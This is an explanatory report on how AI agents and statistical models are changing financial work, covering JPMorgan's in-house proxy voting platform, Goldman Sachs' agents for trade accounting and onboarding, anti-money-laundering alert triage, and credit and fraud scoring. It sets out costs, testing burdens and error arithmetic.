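A fund manager votes the shares it holds for clients, on matters such as who sits on the board, what executives earn and whether to accept a merger. A large manager holds shares in thousands of companies, and most US companies hold their meetings within the same few weeks each spring. Each company publishes a document before its meeting that sets out the proposals. The proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis read these documents, recommend how to vote on each proposal and help clients cast their votes.

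In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, told staff in a memo that it would replace proxy advisers in the United States with its own platform, Proxy IQ. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and Reuters' *JPMorgan’s asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026) confirmed it from the memo. JPMorgan said no other major investment firm had stopped using proxy advisers entirely.

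JPMorgan's Proxy IQ manages the votes, analyses data from more than 3,000 company meetings a year and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026). It therefore does both the research and the administration that the advisers used to do. It runs on Spectrum, the bank's existing investment data platform, as ESG Today reported in *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. JPMorgan planned to phase it in over the first quarter and use it for all US votes from April 1, according to Particle.news' *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisers With In-House AI for U.S. Shareholder Votes*.

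Of the four outcomes, JPMorgan's switch to Proxy IQ is closest to rebuilding, because a vendor lost a customer that now runs its own narrow tool. It is unclear whether JPMorgan used a coding agent to write Proxy IQ, or how much of the analysis a general language model does. The advisers sold the judgement of the people who read the documents as well as software, so Proxy IQ also replaced some human work at another company.

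JPMorgan had reasons to leave that had nothing to do with AI. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had attacked the advisers for years and called them "incompetent", as Torrenzano (2026) recalls in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. Elon Musk also attacked them, calling them "corporate terrorists" after ISS recommended that Tesla's shareholders reject his pay package of nearly $1 trillion. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order about them and said they used their power to promote "radical politically-motivated agendas", according to Fox (2026) in *JPMorgan’s Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors*.

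The order also created legal risk. According to Fenwick's *AI is Coming for Proxy Advisory Firms* (2026), it directed federal agencies to supervise the advisers more closely and to investigate possible breaches of antitrust law and of rules against unfair competition and deception. JPMorgan's memo came within weeks. A bank that follows the recommendations of firms under investigation may have to explain why, and it can avoid this by dropping them. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) also places JPMorgan's decision in the context of growing regulatory pressure.

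It is therefore hard to say how much AI contributed to JPMorgan's decision to leave. JPMorgan might have wanted to leave anyway, and AI may have made that affordable, since the alternative was to hire many more people to read 3,000 sets of documents. A second large manager making the same move without any quarrel with the advisers would be better evidence.

Leaving a proxy adviser also has drawbacks. A bank may lend to the same companies whose executives' pay it votes on, and an outside adviser gives it some distance from that conflict of interest. Proxy IQ's recommendations come from inside the bank. Companies may also have more work. A post on the lawyers' site TheCorporateCounsel.net, *JP Morgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with Internal AI Platform, “Proxy IQ”* (2026), describes a "fragmentation era" for investor votes. A company planning a controversial pay proposal could once predict many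 of the votes by studying two advisers' policies. If every large manager builds its own system, the company will have to work out each one separately.

### Private data and public documents

The two kinds of vendor differ mainly in where their material comes from. An agent can read anything a company publishes for its shareholders, but not what exchanges and brokers release only under licence. FactSet sells some products based on public material and others based on licensed material, so the same difference exists within its own catalogue.

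| Product | Original source | What a client needs to do without the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Live share prices | Stock exchanges | A licence from each exchange |
| Average of analysts' profit forecasts | Brokers | An agreement with each broker |
| Company accounts in a standard format | Public filings | An agent that extracts the figures, and a way to check them |
| Voting recommendations | Public meeting documents | An agent that reads the documents, and a voting policy |

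The top two rows are safe from agents, but not from competing vendors that have signed the same agreements. Voting recommendations are the most exposed, partly because the documents are public. Two managers can also reasonably vote differently on the same pay proposal, so a client loses little if its own system disagrees with ISS. The client may even prefer a system that applies its own policy.

It is harder to predict whether FactSet will lose customers for its data on company accounts. The filings are free, and on Finance Agent v2 the best agents already score above 80% at extracting and calculating reported figures. But a fund that compares 500 companies on ten figures each needs 5,000 numbers. Even an agent that was right 99% of the time would get about 50 of them wrong, and the fund would not know which. FactSet can spread the cost of checking its figures over more than 9,100 clients,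 while a fund that extracts its own must pay for all the checking itself. FactSet's advantage will shrink as agents become cheaper and more accurate.

Some vendors that analyse public documents have a different kind of protection. Moody's, whose shares also fell in February, sells credit ratings based largely on borrowers' published accounts. A bank could have an agent produce a similar rating, and many banks already rate borrowers themselves. But a company that issues a bond needs a rating that outside investors will accept, and they have little reason to trust one produced by the company or its bank. Proxy advisers have less of this protection, because a fund manager can act on its own recommendation without needing anyone else to accept it.

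JPMorgan can spread the cost of one voting system over $7 trillion of assets, while a manager with $5 billion would have to build much the same system to vote on far fewer shares. Vendors are therefore likely to lose their largest clients first. This has not happened at FactSet, where more than 90% of the 50 largest clients use at least four of its AI products.

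## Goldman Sachs: agents for trade accounting and client onboarding

A fund manager can connect an agent to FactSet fairly easily because FactSet has already organized the data, but a bank has to organize its own records before an agent can work on them. Goldman Sachs has been working with Anthropic to build such agents for trade accounting and client onboarding. When the project became public in February 2026, Anthropic's engineers had been working inside Goldman's teams for about six months, according to AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process-heavy work* (2026).

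### Work that the rules leave over

Goldman uses rule-based systems for trade accounting and client onboarding, but it also employs thousands of people to do this work. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, explained in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that good rule-based systems handle most cases, but when a bank processes hundreds of millions of transactions a day, even a small share of exceptions keeps many people busy.

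In onboarding, an exception might be a driving licence that is about to expire. Goldman's agents read the client's documents, pick out the people and companies named in them, and decide whether to ask for another document. If a client and their spouse both own part of a company, the agent should notice that the spouse needs a separate identity check. Argenti calls these choices "micro decisions within boundaries".

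Much of the labour in trade accounting goes into reconciliation, according to Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. An agent can extract amounts from confirmations and bank statements and match them with the ledger.

Bandyopadhyay stresses that the accounting system and the compliance platform remain the systems of record, not Anthropic's model, Claude. People still handle exceptions and make final decisions. Goldman has not said publicly whether either agent can write to the ledger or the client database. This matters for safety because a bad ledger entry may affect a payment or a regulatory return before anyone corrects it.

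Goldman may eventually remove human approval. In October 2026, Argenti said one aim of the bank's AI work is to redesign large processes to run from end to end with no human step (Constantin, 2026, *Goldman's Marco Argenti*).

So far, Goldman is layering agents on top of rules-based systems. Argenti said that neural networks "complement a rules-based system" and that the combination can get close to handling 100% of cases. He also told CNBC in February that Goldman could cut out some outside providers as the technology matures. Dropping a software provider could mean replacement or rebuilding, but if the provider supplies people who check documents, the agent would only be taking over human work.

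Goldman has restricted GitHub's coding tools and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, largely to engineers and quantitative staff, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026). An onboarding team that wanted to replace a vendor's product with its own software would therefore probably need engineers to write it.

### No published results

Goldman has put off reporting on its AI work before. In October 2025 it promised progress markers for its January earnings call, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Makes AI the Centerpiece of Q3 Earnings*. In January, chief executive David Solomon told analysts that the bank lacked "the full confidence to put information out publicly", the technology news site The Stack (2026) reported. Solomon promised more information over the following quarters.

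By early December 2026, Goldman had not published a launch date for either agent, the number of cases they handle or their error rates. There is no public evidence that the project has worked, but the missing information doesn't show that it has failed, because a bank has good reasons to keep the error rates of its compliance checks private.

The progress Goldman reports may leave out trade accounting, which is half of the project. Solomon's updates cover six priority areas, which Banking Exchange lists as client onboarding, vendor management, regulatory reporting, lending, enterprise risk management and sales enablement.

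Other figures are weak evidence of what these two agents have achieved. Argenti said in October that teams now finish three-month projects in two months, but he was describing AI's effect on projects across the bank and gave no figures for onboarding. Goldman's headcount fell by 800 in the year to September, according to Butcher, in *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used to be*. That is under 2% of its roughly 47,000 staff, and nobody has tied the fall to these agents. The bank's chief financial officer, Denis Coleman, talked mainly about businesses that can grow without extra people.

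### What it costs to fit an agent into a bank

On the first-quarter earnings call, Coleman said that early lessons from the AI programme had led Goldman to speed up its move to the cloud and its spending on data quality, according to a second article from The Stack (2026). An agent needs access to the systems of record, and these often disagree. One client may appear under three spellings and two account numbers. An experienced clerk knows that these are the same company, but someone has to link the records for an agent. Argenti warned in 2024 that if the source data are wrong, generative AI will make the error look plausible.

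The bank then has to set permissions. An onboarding agent needs to see passports and ownership records, but it should not be able to open files on a confidential takeover involving the same client. The bank can start from staff permissions, but these often rely on people choosing not to look at everything they can open. The bank also has to decide whether to run the model on its own machines or the supplier's, and how long the supplier may keep the data.

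The agent will meet cases it can't settle, so the bank has to decide in advance when the agent must stop, who takes over and what that person gets to see. The agent will save little work if it passes on too many cases, but if it passes on too few, it will guess at some that it should have left to a person.

To measure how often the agent is wrong, the bank needs a test set, a collection of cases with known right answers. The set may need thousands of cases. An agent that errs in one case out of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 random cases all right, because 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. So even if the agent makes no mistakes on 3,000 cases, the bank can conclude only that the error rate is below 0.1%, with about 95% confidence. If an expert needs half an hour to establish the right answer to each case, the set takes 1,500 hours to prepare. The bank can't reuse past decisions as the answers,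 because staff got some of them wrong.

Random cases also miss rare problems. An article on Goldman's AI work from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *高盛的“AI实战”*, recommends adding outdated documents, contradictory data, duplicate submissions, failed connections and questions with no answer. It also suggests that firms record how many answers were right, how often a person had to step in and how long the agent took to recover from a failure.

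The next stage is parallel running, in which the old process continues while the agent works on the same cases without its answers taking effect. The bank pays for both, and staff have to investigate every case where the results differ. A short trial is cheaper but may miss the end of the financial year, when there are many unusual entries.

Staff review continues after launch and may be the largest cost. Argenti expects the same staff to handle five to ten times as many cases. Someone who now spends an hour on a case would have six to twelve minutes. But Chris Churchman, who runs Marquee, Goldman's digital platform for clients, has pointed out that an answer with 90% of its facts right can be worthless, because the reader doesn't know which 10% are wrong and has to check everything.

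Both can be right if ordinary software does most of the checking. Bandyopadhyay gives the example of a settlement amount, which a program can compare with the ledger. If the two agree, the agent has almost certainly read the figure correctly. If they differ, a person has to find out whether the agent misread the document or the trade has a real break. For onboarding, there is usually no comparable record of clients' spouses and their shareholdings to check against. Argenti's figure of five to ten times is therefore more plausible for trade accounting than for onboarding.

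Finally, the bank has to repeat much of the testing when the model changes. AI News names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model behind Goldman's agents, but Anthropic released it in the same week the project became public, so the engineers must have started with an earlier model. Anthropic has since released others, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 5.5. Argenti says models are very sensitive to how people prompt them, so instructions that worked with one version may work less well with the next. Rerunning 3,000 test cases costs little, but experts have to examine each answer that changes. US model-risk guidance excludes agents, but a bank that relies on its test results has a practical reason to update them.

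Some of this work lasts longer than the rest. Churchman recalls that early models could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, so developers built elaborate systems to split documents. Much of that effort lost its value once models could read far longer documents. Linked client records and a map of who may see what will still be useful with the next model.

### When switching pays

A bank gains from switching if the yearly savings, over the time it uses the agent, exceed the cost of getting there and the cost of any additional mistakes:

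*T* × (*O* − *A*) > *I* + *V* + *P* + *L*

Here *T* is the number of years of use, *O* is the annual cost of the old way of working, and *A* is the annual cost of the agent, including staff review. *I*, *V* and *P* are the costs of integration, validation and parallel running, and *L* is the added losses the bank expects over the whole period.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Goldman's. If the old process costs $4.0 million a year and the agent costs $1.5 million, the bank saves $2.5 million a year. If integration, validation and parallel running cost $5 million up front, the bank would recover that in two years.

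Now suppose the agent makes slightly more mistakes than the staff did. If it handles 100,000 cases a year, one extra error per 1,000 cases adds 100 errors. At an average of $10,000 each, they cost $1 million a year. The yearly gain drops to $1.5 million and the payback time rises to 3.3 years. Spending another $1 million a year on revalidation would have the same effect.

The average also hides how much the cost varies from one error to another. Most of those 100 errors might cost almost nothing, while one missed sanctions match could lead to a fine larger than all the savings. A bank can't estimate the chance of such an event well from a few thousand test cases, which is a reason to keep a person or a rule engine in sanctions screening even when the average looks favourable.

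A payback time of 3.3 years is long for this technology. Goldman's project is less than a year and a half old, and newer versions have already replaced the model several times. A bank might reasonably wait, since a later model could be easier to install and make fewer mistakes. But it would lose $2.5 million in savings for each year it waited, and it would still have to do much of the work on its data.

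### What cheaper models change

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This decline affects only part of *A* and no other term in the condition.

Suppose the agent's $1.5 million cost consists of $0.5 million for the model, $0.4 million to license an old matching engine the bank has kept, and $0.6 million for review and upkeep. If the model's price fell 13-fold, its share would drop to about $38,000.

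| Illustrative case | Yearly gain | Payback on $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $2.50 million | 2.0 years |
| Model 13 times cheaper | $2.96 million | 1.7 years |
| Another $1 million a year in losses or revalidation | $1.50 million | 3.3 years |
| Both changes | $1.96 million | 2.5 years |

In the starting case, halving the up-front cost would shorten the payback period to one year, while a free model would shorten it only to 1.7 years.

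The bank also has to change models to get most of the price cut, because Epoch AI's figure compares the cheapest way to reach a score at different dates. If retesting costs $0.3 million, the first change is worthwhile because it saves $0.46 million a year. Another 13-fold cut would save only about $36,000 a year, so the bank would have little financial reason to change again. It may still have to change models, because suppliers eventually withdraw old ones.

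Better models could reduce the other terms. A model that makes fewer mistakes lowers expected losses and needs less review, and coding agents can do some of the integration. Goldman's developers had already been using Claude with Devin, Cognition's coding agent, before the bank tried Claude in operations. But these gains come from more capable models, so a bank doesn't get them by paying less for a model that is only as capable as last year's.

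The model's share of the working time can be small. Duco, a London company that sells reconciliation software, says its agents cut the time needed to build a new reconciliation from two days to four hours, according to A-Team Insight's *Duco’s Post-Trade Agents Seen Substantially Reducing Reconciliation Times*. The agents worked for only about 20 minutes of that, IBS Intelligence reports, and people spent the rest reviewing the result, so even an instant model would leave about three hours and 40 minutes of work. These are the vendor's own figures, and they cover setting up a reconciliation, not running it every day.

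### The reconciliation vendors' reply

Duco argues that agents will still need its matching engine, which pairs records from different sources. Its chief executive, Christian Nentwich, told A-Team Insight that a firm could give a model all the data and ask it to find and assess the mismatches, but this fails on both cost and regulation. In Duco's design, the matching, the rules and the audit log remain ordinary software that gives the same result every time. The agent chooses which of these tools to use, and each use leaves an entry that an auditor can inspect.

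Nentwich also gives a technical reason to limit what the agent handles. He told A-Team Insight that when Duco tried to give a model 160 tools at once, the tool descriptions overloaded it and "it starts hallucinating". This problem may be temporary, like the limit on document length that Churchman's developers had to work around.

Duco has an obvious interest in this argument, because a model that could do the matching alone would threaten its business. Its engine processes 20 billion transactions a month for more than 200 clients, according to Compare the Cloud's *Duco opens agentic post-trade platform to financial services as settlement windows shrink*. On November 25, 2026, the company made its connector for outside agents generally available, according to Business Quarter's *Duco connects external AI to financial operations* (2026). The connector lets a bank use its own agent while still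 paying Duco for the engine.

The cost half of the argument is getting weaker. If a model cost a tenth of a cent per transaction, an illustrative price, running Duco's monthly volume through it would cost $20 million. If prices fell at Epoch AI's rate, that would drop to $1.5 million after one year and about $120,000 after two.

Accuracy is a stronger reason to keep the engine. A model that wrongly matched one transaction in 100,000 would make 200,000 mistakes a month at Duco's volume, scattered in no obvious pattern. A matching engine can also be wrong, but a bad rule fails the same way every time, so staff who find one case can search for the others. Removing the engine would also save less than automating the work around it. In the illustrative bank, switching it off would save the $0.4 million annual licence. If the additional validation and parallel running cost $2 million, the switch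 would take five years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of any false matches.

A large bank could build its own matching engine instead of buying one from Duco, because matching software follows explicit rules that coding agents can write and people can test. Vendors are also making these rules easier to write. *Gresham launches AI tool to speed up reconciliations* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product from Duco's competitor Gresham that turns a plain description of a firm's needs into matching rules, so that staff without specialist training can set up a reconciliation. Clients have often stayed with a vendor partly because rewriting hundreds of these set-ups elsewhere was too much work. Tools like Gresham's reduce that work, including for clients that want to leave Gresham.

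Vendors are also moving into the work that Goldman is giving to Claude. Smartstream, another competitor, is adding agents to its own product that can investigate a break, act on it and close it, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Smartstream to release new version of Smart Reconciliations Premium*. A bank that buys these agents avoids much of the integration, because the vendor has already connected them to the engine. But a bank that builds its own agent can use it across several vendors' systems and keep it when the bank replaces one of them.

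## Money-laundering monitoring: agents that investigate what older systems flag

Anti-money-laundering software flags suspicious payments for people to investigate, much as reconciliation software lists breaks. Human analysts normally review every alert, but more than 95% are false, according to industry estimates cited in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), a paper on experimental detection methods. US financial institutions spend an estimated $35 to $40 billion a year on anti-money-laundering work, according to FIS (2026), a banking software company that sells an agent for it.

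### From a flagged payment to a report

Suppose a student's bank account has been quiet for a year. Then in one week it receives nine payments from strangers, and the student sends nearly all the money abroad within hours. The student may be a money mule, someone who passes on the proceeds of fraud, knowingly or not.

The bank's monitoring system adds up each customer's recent transactions and applies rules, such as a limit on payments to new recipients within a set number of days. Some banks also score each customer with a statistical model. If the student's account breaks a rule or scores above a threshold, the system raises an alert.

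An analyst then reviews the account's history, what the student told the bank about their income, earlier alerts, and who sent and received the money. The student may have collected rent from flatmates and paid a landlord overseas. If so, the analyst notes the explanation and closes the alert. Otherwise, the case goes to an investigator. If the activity still looks suspicious after the investigation, the bank files a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The report includes a written account of what happened.

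Most alerts are false because launderers are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 customers are laundering money, a rule that flags 90% of them and only 2% of the honest customers will raise 90 real alerts and 1,998 false ones. About 96% of its alerts will be false.

No public count of alerts across the industry appears to exist, and the false-alert rate depends on what a bank is looking for. At the Singapore bank OCBC, analysts confirmed 61% of the suspected money mules that the old rules flagged.

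### What agents do with an alert

Agents have mostly taken over gathering evidence. FIS built its agent with Anthropic, and BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first banks to work with it. When a case opens, the agent collects records from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns and points investigators to the riskiest cases. Investigators still make every decision. FIS promised to cut investigations to minutes but published no measurements. In October it began offering the agent to all US banks, including non-clients, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

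Agents halved the time it takes First National Bank of Omaha to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts, according to Crosman's *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026). The supplier's case study, Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, claims the 50% saving only for sanctions alerts and for deeper checks on riskier customers, so the saving on transaction alerts is less certain.

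Developers also want agents to help write suspicious activity reports. FIS expects its agent to improve the narratives in these reports, and *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) is a research paper on using agents for such narratives.

There is less evidence of agents closing alerts themselves. The vendor Castellum.AI claims its agent resolves up to 95% of alerts from checks against sanctions lists, lists of politicians and negative news (Cross, 2026, *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*). The agent connects to a LexisNexis screening product. These name alerts are easier to settle than transaction alerts, which require working out why somebody moved money.

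No bank has publicly reported using an agent to scan every transaction. Even in research, agents usually start from a lead. In *AMLBench* (2026), a test of tracing illicit funds across blockchains, the agent receives initial clues and a time window. It then chooses a query, reads the matching transfers and decides where to look next.

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose a way to make a language model's advice on alerts easier to check. Without controls, a model may invent facts or give reasons that don't match its decision. In their design, the model first receives the evidence: policy guidance, the customer's background, the trigger for the alert and the related transactions. It must cite this evidence and list separately what supports its recommendation, what contradicts it and what is missing. The system then changes a few details of the case and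 checks whether the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. If the student's money had gone to a landlord, for example, the model should rate the case as less suspicious and explain why. Torres and colleagues conclude that a model with these controls can support analysts while keeping decisions traceable.

### OCBC's mule detector

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written by OCBC staff, gives the most detailed account of a live system. The system scores customers using many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It uses 280 facts about each customer, such as how the past week's activity compares with that of the past 180 days. Zhang and colleagues trained it on customers whom the police or the bank's analysts had identified as money mules, along with others who were not.

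A second program calculates how much each fact raised or lowered the customer's score. A language model turns the ten most important facts into a short explanation, with instructions not to speculate beyond them. The model runs on the bank's own hardware, so customer data stays inside the bank. An analyst reviews every alert before the bank acts.

Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

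| Per month | Old rules | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 211 | 302 |
| Share that analysts confirmed | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
| False alerts | about 82 | about 33 |

The number of confirmed mules roughly doubled while false alerts fell by more than half. Zhang and colleagues report a smaller gain, 60% more detections than existing reviews produced, probably because they used a different baseline. This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the increase could reflect more mule activity. The analysts who confirmed the cases had also just read a list of reasons to be suspicious, which may have made them more likely to agree.

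This improvement came from replacing one specialized system, the rules, with another, the scoring model. General-purpose agents had no part in it. The language model only explains a score it has already received and does not choose what to investigate. Analysts said the explanations made their work easier, but the study did not measure how much time this saved.

### The arithmetic of closing alerts

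Letting an agent close alerts would save more work than having it gather evidence, but some real cases would never reach a person. In this hypothetical example, a bank has 100,000 alerts, of which 5,000 deserve a report. The agent closes 60% of the false alerts and 2% of the real ones.

| | Real cases | False alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Closed by the agent | 100 | 57,000 | 57,100 |
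| Left for analysts | 4,900 | 38,000 | 42,900 |

The agent removes 57,000 unnecessary reviews and misses 100 cases. At half an hour per review, the bank saves 28,500 hours a year, or the work of about 16 people.

Whether 100 missed cases is a lot depends on how many the analysts miss, but there seems to be no published error rate for them. Their error rate is hard to measure because nobody reopens most closed alerts, and a launderer the bank never catches looks like an honest customer in its records.

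Suppose analysts wrongly close 5% of the real cases they see. Without the agent, they miss 250. If the agent reviews the alerts first, it misses 100 real cases and the analysts miss 245 of the remaining 4,900, for a total of 345. An agent with a lower error rate than the analysts can therefore still increase the number of missed cases, because its errors are added to theirs. To bring the total back to 250, the analysts would have to cut their error rate to about 3%. That may be achievable, since they would have fewer than half as many alerts to review.

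The bank could also use the freed time to lower its alert threshold and review customers it now ignores. If 57,000 extra reviews found 100 real cases, or one in 570, the bank would catch as many launderers as before. It might still worry more about the 100 it missed, because its records would show that it had warnings and dismissed them.

Spot checks are a weak safeguard. Only about one in 571 of the agent's closures is wrong, so a reviewer who rechecks 500 of them has a 42% chance of finding no mistakes. If the agent made twice as many mistakes, that chance would still be 17%. Testing the agent on old cases that ended in a report is more efficient. At a 2% error rate, it would wrongly close about 20 out of 1,000 of them. But this test includes only the kinds of laundering that somebody at the bank has already recognized.

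### Scattered errors and shared blind spots

The same number of missed cases can do more harm if they are all alike. Suppose a gang runs five mule accounts in the same way, and each one triggers an alert. If five analysts review one alert each, with a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing it, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five alerts are dismissed is about one in 3,000. If an agent consistently misses that pattern, it will probably dismiss all five, and the gang can then open 50 more accounts.

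Human analysts also make some of the same errors, because those at one bank follow the same manual and rush when the queue is long. But they have different experience, and one may recognize a trick that the others miss. David Dawson, who oversees money-laundering compliance at First National Bank of Omaha, complained in Nasdaq Verafin's case study that manual research gave investigators "variable starting points". An agent makes the work more consistent, but the bank loses the protection that this variation provided.

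A new mule account, for example, has little history. An agent that treated the lack of records as a sign of innocence would keep dismissing such accounts. If many banks buy the same agent, they could all make the same mistake.

One defence is to have part of the system challenge the agent's conclusion. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes this design for cybersecurity alerts. One component plans the search and forms a theory of what happened, a second challenges that theory, and a third decides the case or sends it back for more evidence. But if every component runs on the same language model, they may all miss the same things.

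A stronger check is to compare two systems that work differently. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a design in which a statistical model scores each case and an agent investigates the difficult ones. If their results differ, the case can go to a person. This works only if the agent examines its own evidence. OCBC's language model could not provide such a check, because it receives only the facts that the scoring model identified as important.

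### What US law leaves with the bank

A bank that buys an agent from FIS is still responsible for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act. It must report suspicious activity, generally within 30 days of detecting it, and keep the supporting documents for five years. It also needs internal controls, independent testing, staff training and a compliance officer based in the United States. Rules that FinCEN proposed in April would keep all four requirements, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

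Mistakes can be expensive. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS's US brokerage arm $125 million for wilful violations, the largest such penalty it has imposed on a broker, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

Reports are also confidential. In September, US regulators reminded banks that they may ask a customer about a payment but must not reveal that a report exists. If a bank gave one agent access to both its case files and its customer chat, an answer that revealed a report could break the law. The bank can prevent this by keeping the two sets of permissions separate.

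FinCEN's April proposal would shift attention from technical compliance to whether a bank's programme works. Bank regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in carrying out the programme, according to FinCEN (2026). The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July. Both sets of rules were still proposals in late October, and FinCEN's would take effect 12 months after it issues a final version (K2 Integrity, 2026). On November 17, FinCEN also proposed changes to the rules on checking customers, according to the FDIC (2026).

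The proposal asks banks to concentrate on higher-risk customers, which could encourage them to use agents to clear low-risk alerts. But the Federal Reserve's version would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones. An agent that wrongly closes every alert of a certain kind has arguably caused a systemic failure, so banks would have more reason to worry about its errors than about an analyst misreading one case. The practical effect may be small, though, as Orrick doubts in *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) that the proposal would change much about how firms design their programmes.

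The testing requirement is a practical reason to keep a rule engine underneath the agent. As with sanctions screening, a tester can rerun the rules on old transactions and expect the same alerts, but can't expect that from an agent. Since February, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency have been able to rely more on such tests at banks with up to $30 billion in assets, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*.

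This argument applies to any detector that gives repeatable results, so it isn't a reason to prefer rules to a statistical model like OCBC's. In April, US regulators withdrew a 2021 statement on money-laundering models without replacing it, so banks now have less specific guidance on changing detectors.

### The work agents displace

In money-laundering monitoring, agents have so far been added to older systems rather than replacing them. At First National Bank of Omaha and in FIS's design, agents take over hours of research that people used to do, while other software still raises the alerts. The agents therefore threaten analysts more than they threaten vendors of monitoring software. Analysts won't necessarily lose their jobs, because a bank can move them to harder cases, as the Omaha bank says it is doing.

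Cost alone may not keep banks using the older software for long. If an agent could examine a customer for $1, an illustrative price, examining 25,000 a week at a bank like OCBC would cost $1.3 million a year, and less as models became cheaper. False alerts are a bigger obstacle. An agent that wrongly flagged 1% of those customers would raise about 250 false alerts a week, and OCBC's analysts have time to investigate only about 100.

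## Credit scoring and card fraud: where narrow prediction models hold out

OCBC found more money mules by replacing its rules with a statistical model, and used a language model only to explain the results. Lenders and card networks have used statistical models for decades to predict defaults and fraud. They usually learn the outcome later, when the borrower stops paying or the cardholder disputes the charge, so they have millions of past cases to learn from. General language models have mostly done worse than narrow models at these predictions, and the strongest alternatives to the narrow models are larger specialized ones.

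### From a table to a score

A lender starts with a table of past customers. Each row is a customer and each column is a fact, such as income, debt or missed payments. The last column records whether the customer defaulted.

Logistic regression, the traditional method, weights each fact, adds the results to get a total, *s*, and converts that total into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Suppose a typical applicant has a total of −3, which means a 4.7% chance of default. If a recent missed payment adds 0.8 and a credit card near its limit adds 0.5, an otherwise typical applicant with both has a total of −1.7 and a 15% chance of default.

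Boosted decision trees, the method OCBC uses, replace the fixed weights with hundreds of small flow charts of yes-or-no questions, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A missed payment can then count for more on a new account than on a 20-year-old one, without anyone specifying this in advance. XGBoost and LightGBM are widely used programs for this method. For card fraud, the columns describe the payment and the card's recent history, such as the number of purchases in the past hour.

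Lenders use default probabilities to set interest rates, so the probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often borrowers actually default. If a lender expects to lose 60% of a $10,000 loan when the borrower defaults, a 2% chance of default costs it $120 on average and a 4% chance costs $240. A lender whose model predicts 2% when the true chance is 4% will undercharge.

Identical applicants should get identical credit scores. A fraud score has to arrive in about a tenth of a second, because a customer is waiting at the till. When a US lender refuses credit, it has to be able to explain why.

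### Language models against boosted trees

Researchers usually compare these models by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random customer who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used 396,000 loans from the US platform LendingClub to compare LightGBM with three small open language models. All four models used the same 21 facts about each borrower. LightGBM was trained on 80% of the loans, while the language models were given no past cases. LightGBM had an AUC of 0.73, and the best language model had 0.67.

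A stronger language model also scored below the specialized models. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 twelve worked examples and asked it about 2,000 credit card customers. Its AUC was 0.72, slightly below logistic regression's 0.73. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a boosted-tree model both scored 0.79 after training on 24,000 customers.

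Claude caught 47% of the defaulters, compared with the forest's 37%. But it flagged about 20% of all customers, while the forest flagged 12%, and any model catches more defaulters if it flags more people. When Datta and Prahallad retrained the forest with extra copies of past defaulters, it caught 56%, at about the same precision as Claude. So Claude's apparent advantage came mostly from flagging more customers.

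Datta and Prahallad also combined the two models. Claude's AUC rose to 0.78 when they added the forest's probability to its prompt. Adding Claude's answer to the forest's inputs did not improve the forest, because that answer was based only on data the forest already had. The small study tested one language model on one dataset, with extended reasoning switched off, so a newer model that reasons at length might do better.

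*VRLLM* (2026) tested a range of leading models on 10,000 of a company's own transactions and found a larger gap. Each model gave every transaction a score from 1 to 1,000. At the low false-alarm rate the business requires, none of the models caught any bad transactions. This can happen even if a model has learned something from the data, because many transactions can share the top score. Suppose the company can tolerate nine false alarms among 9,000 honest transactions. If a model gives its top score to 50 honest transactions, flagging only the top score already produces too many false alarms, however many bad transactions also got that score. *VRLLM* concludes that the models are improving but still need training on the task to produce finely graded scores.

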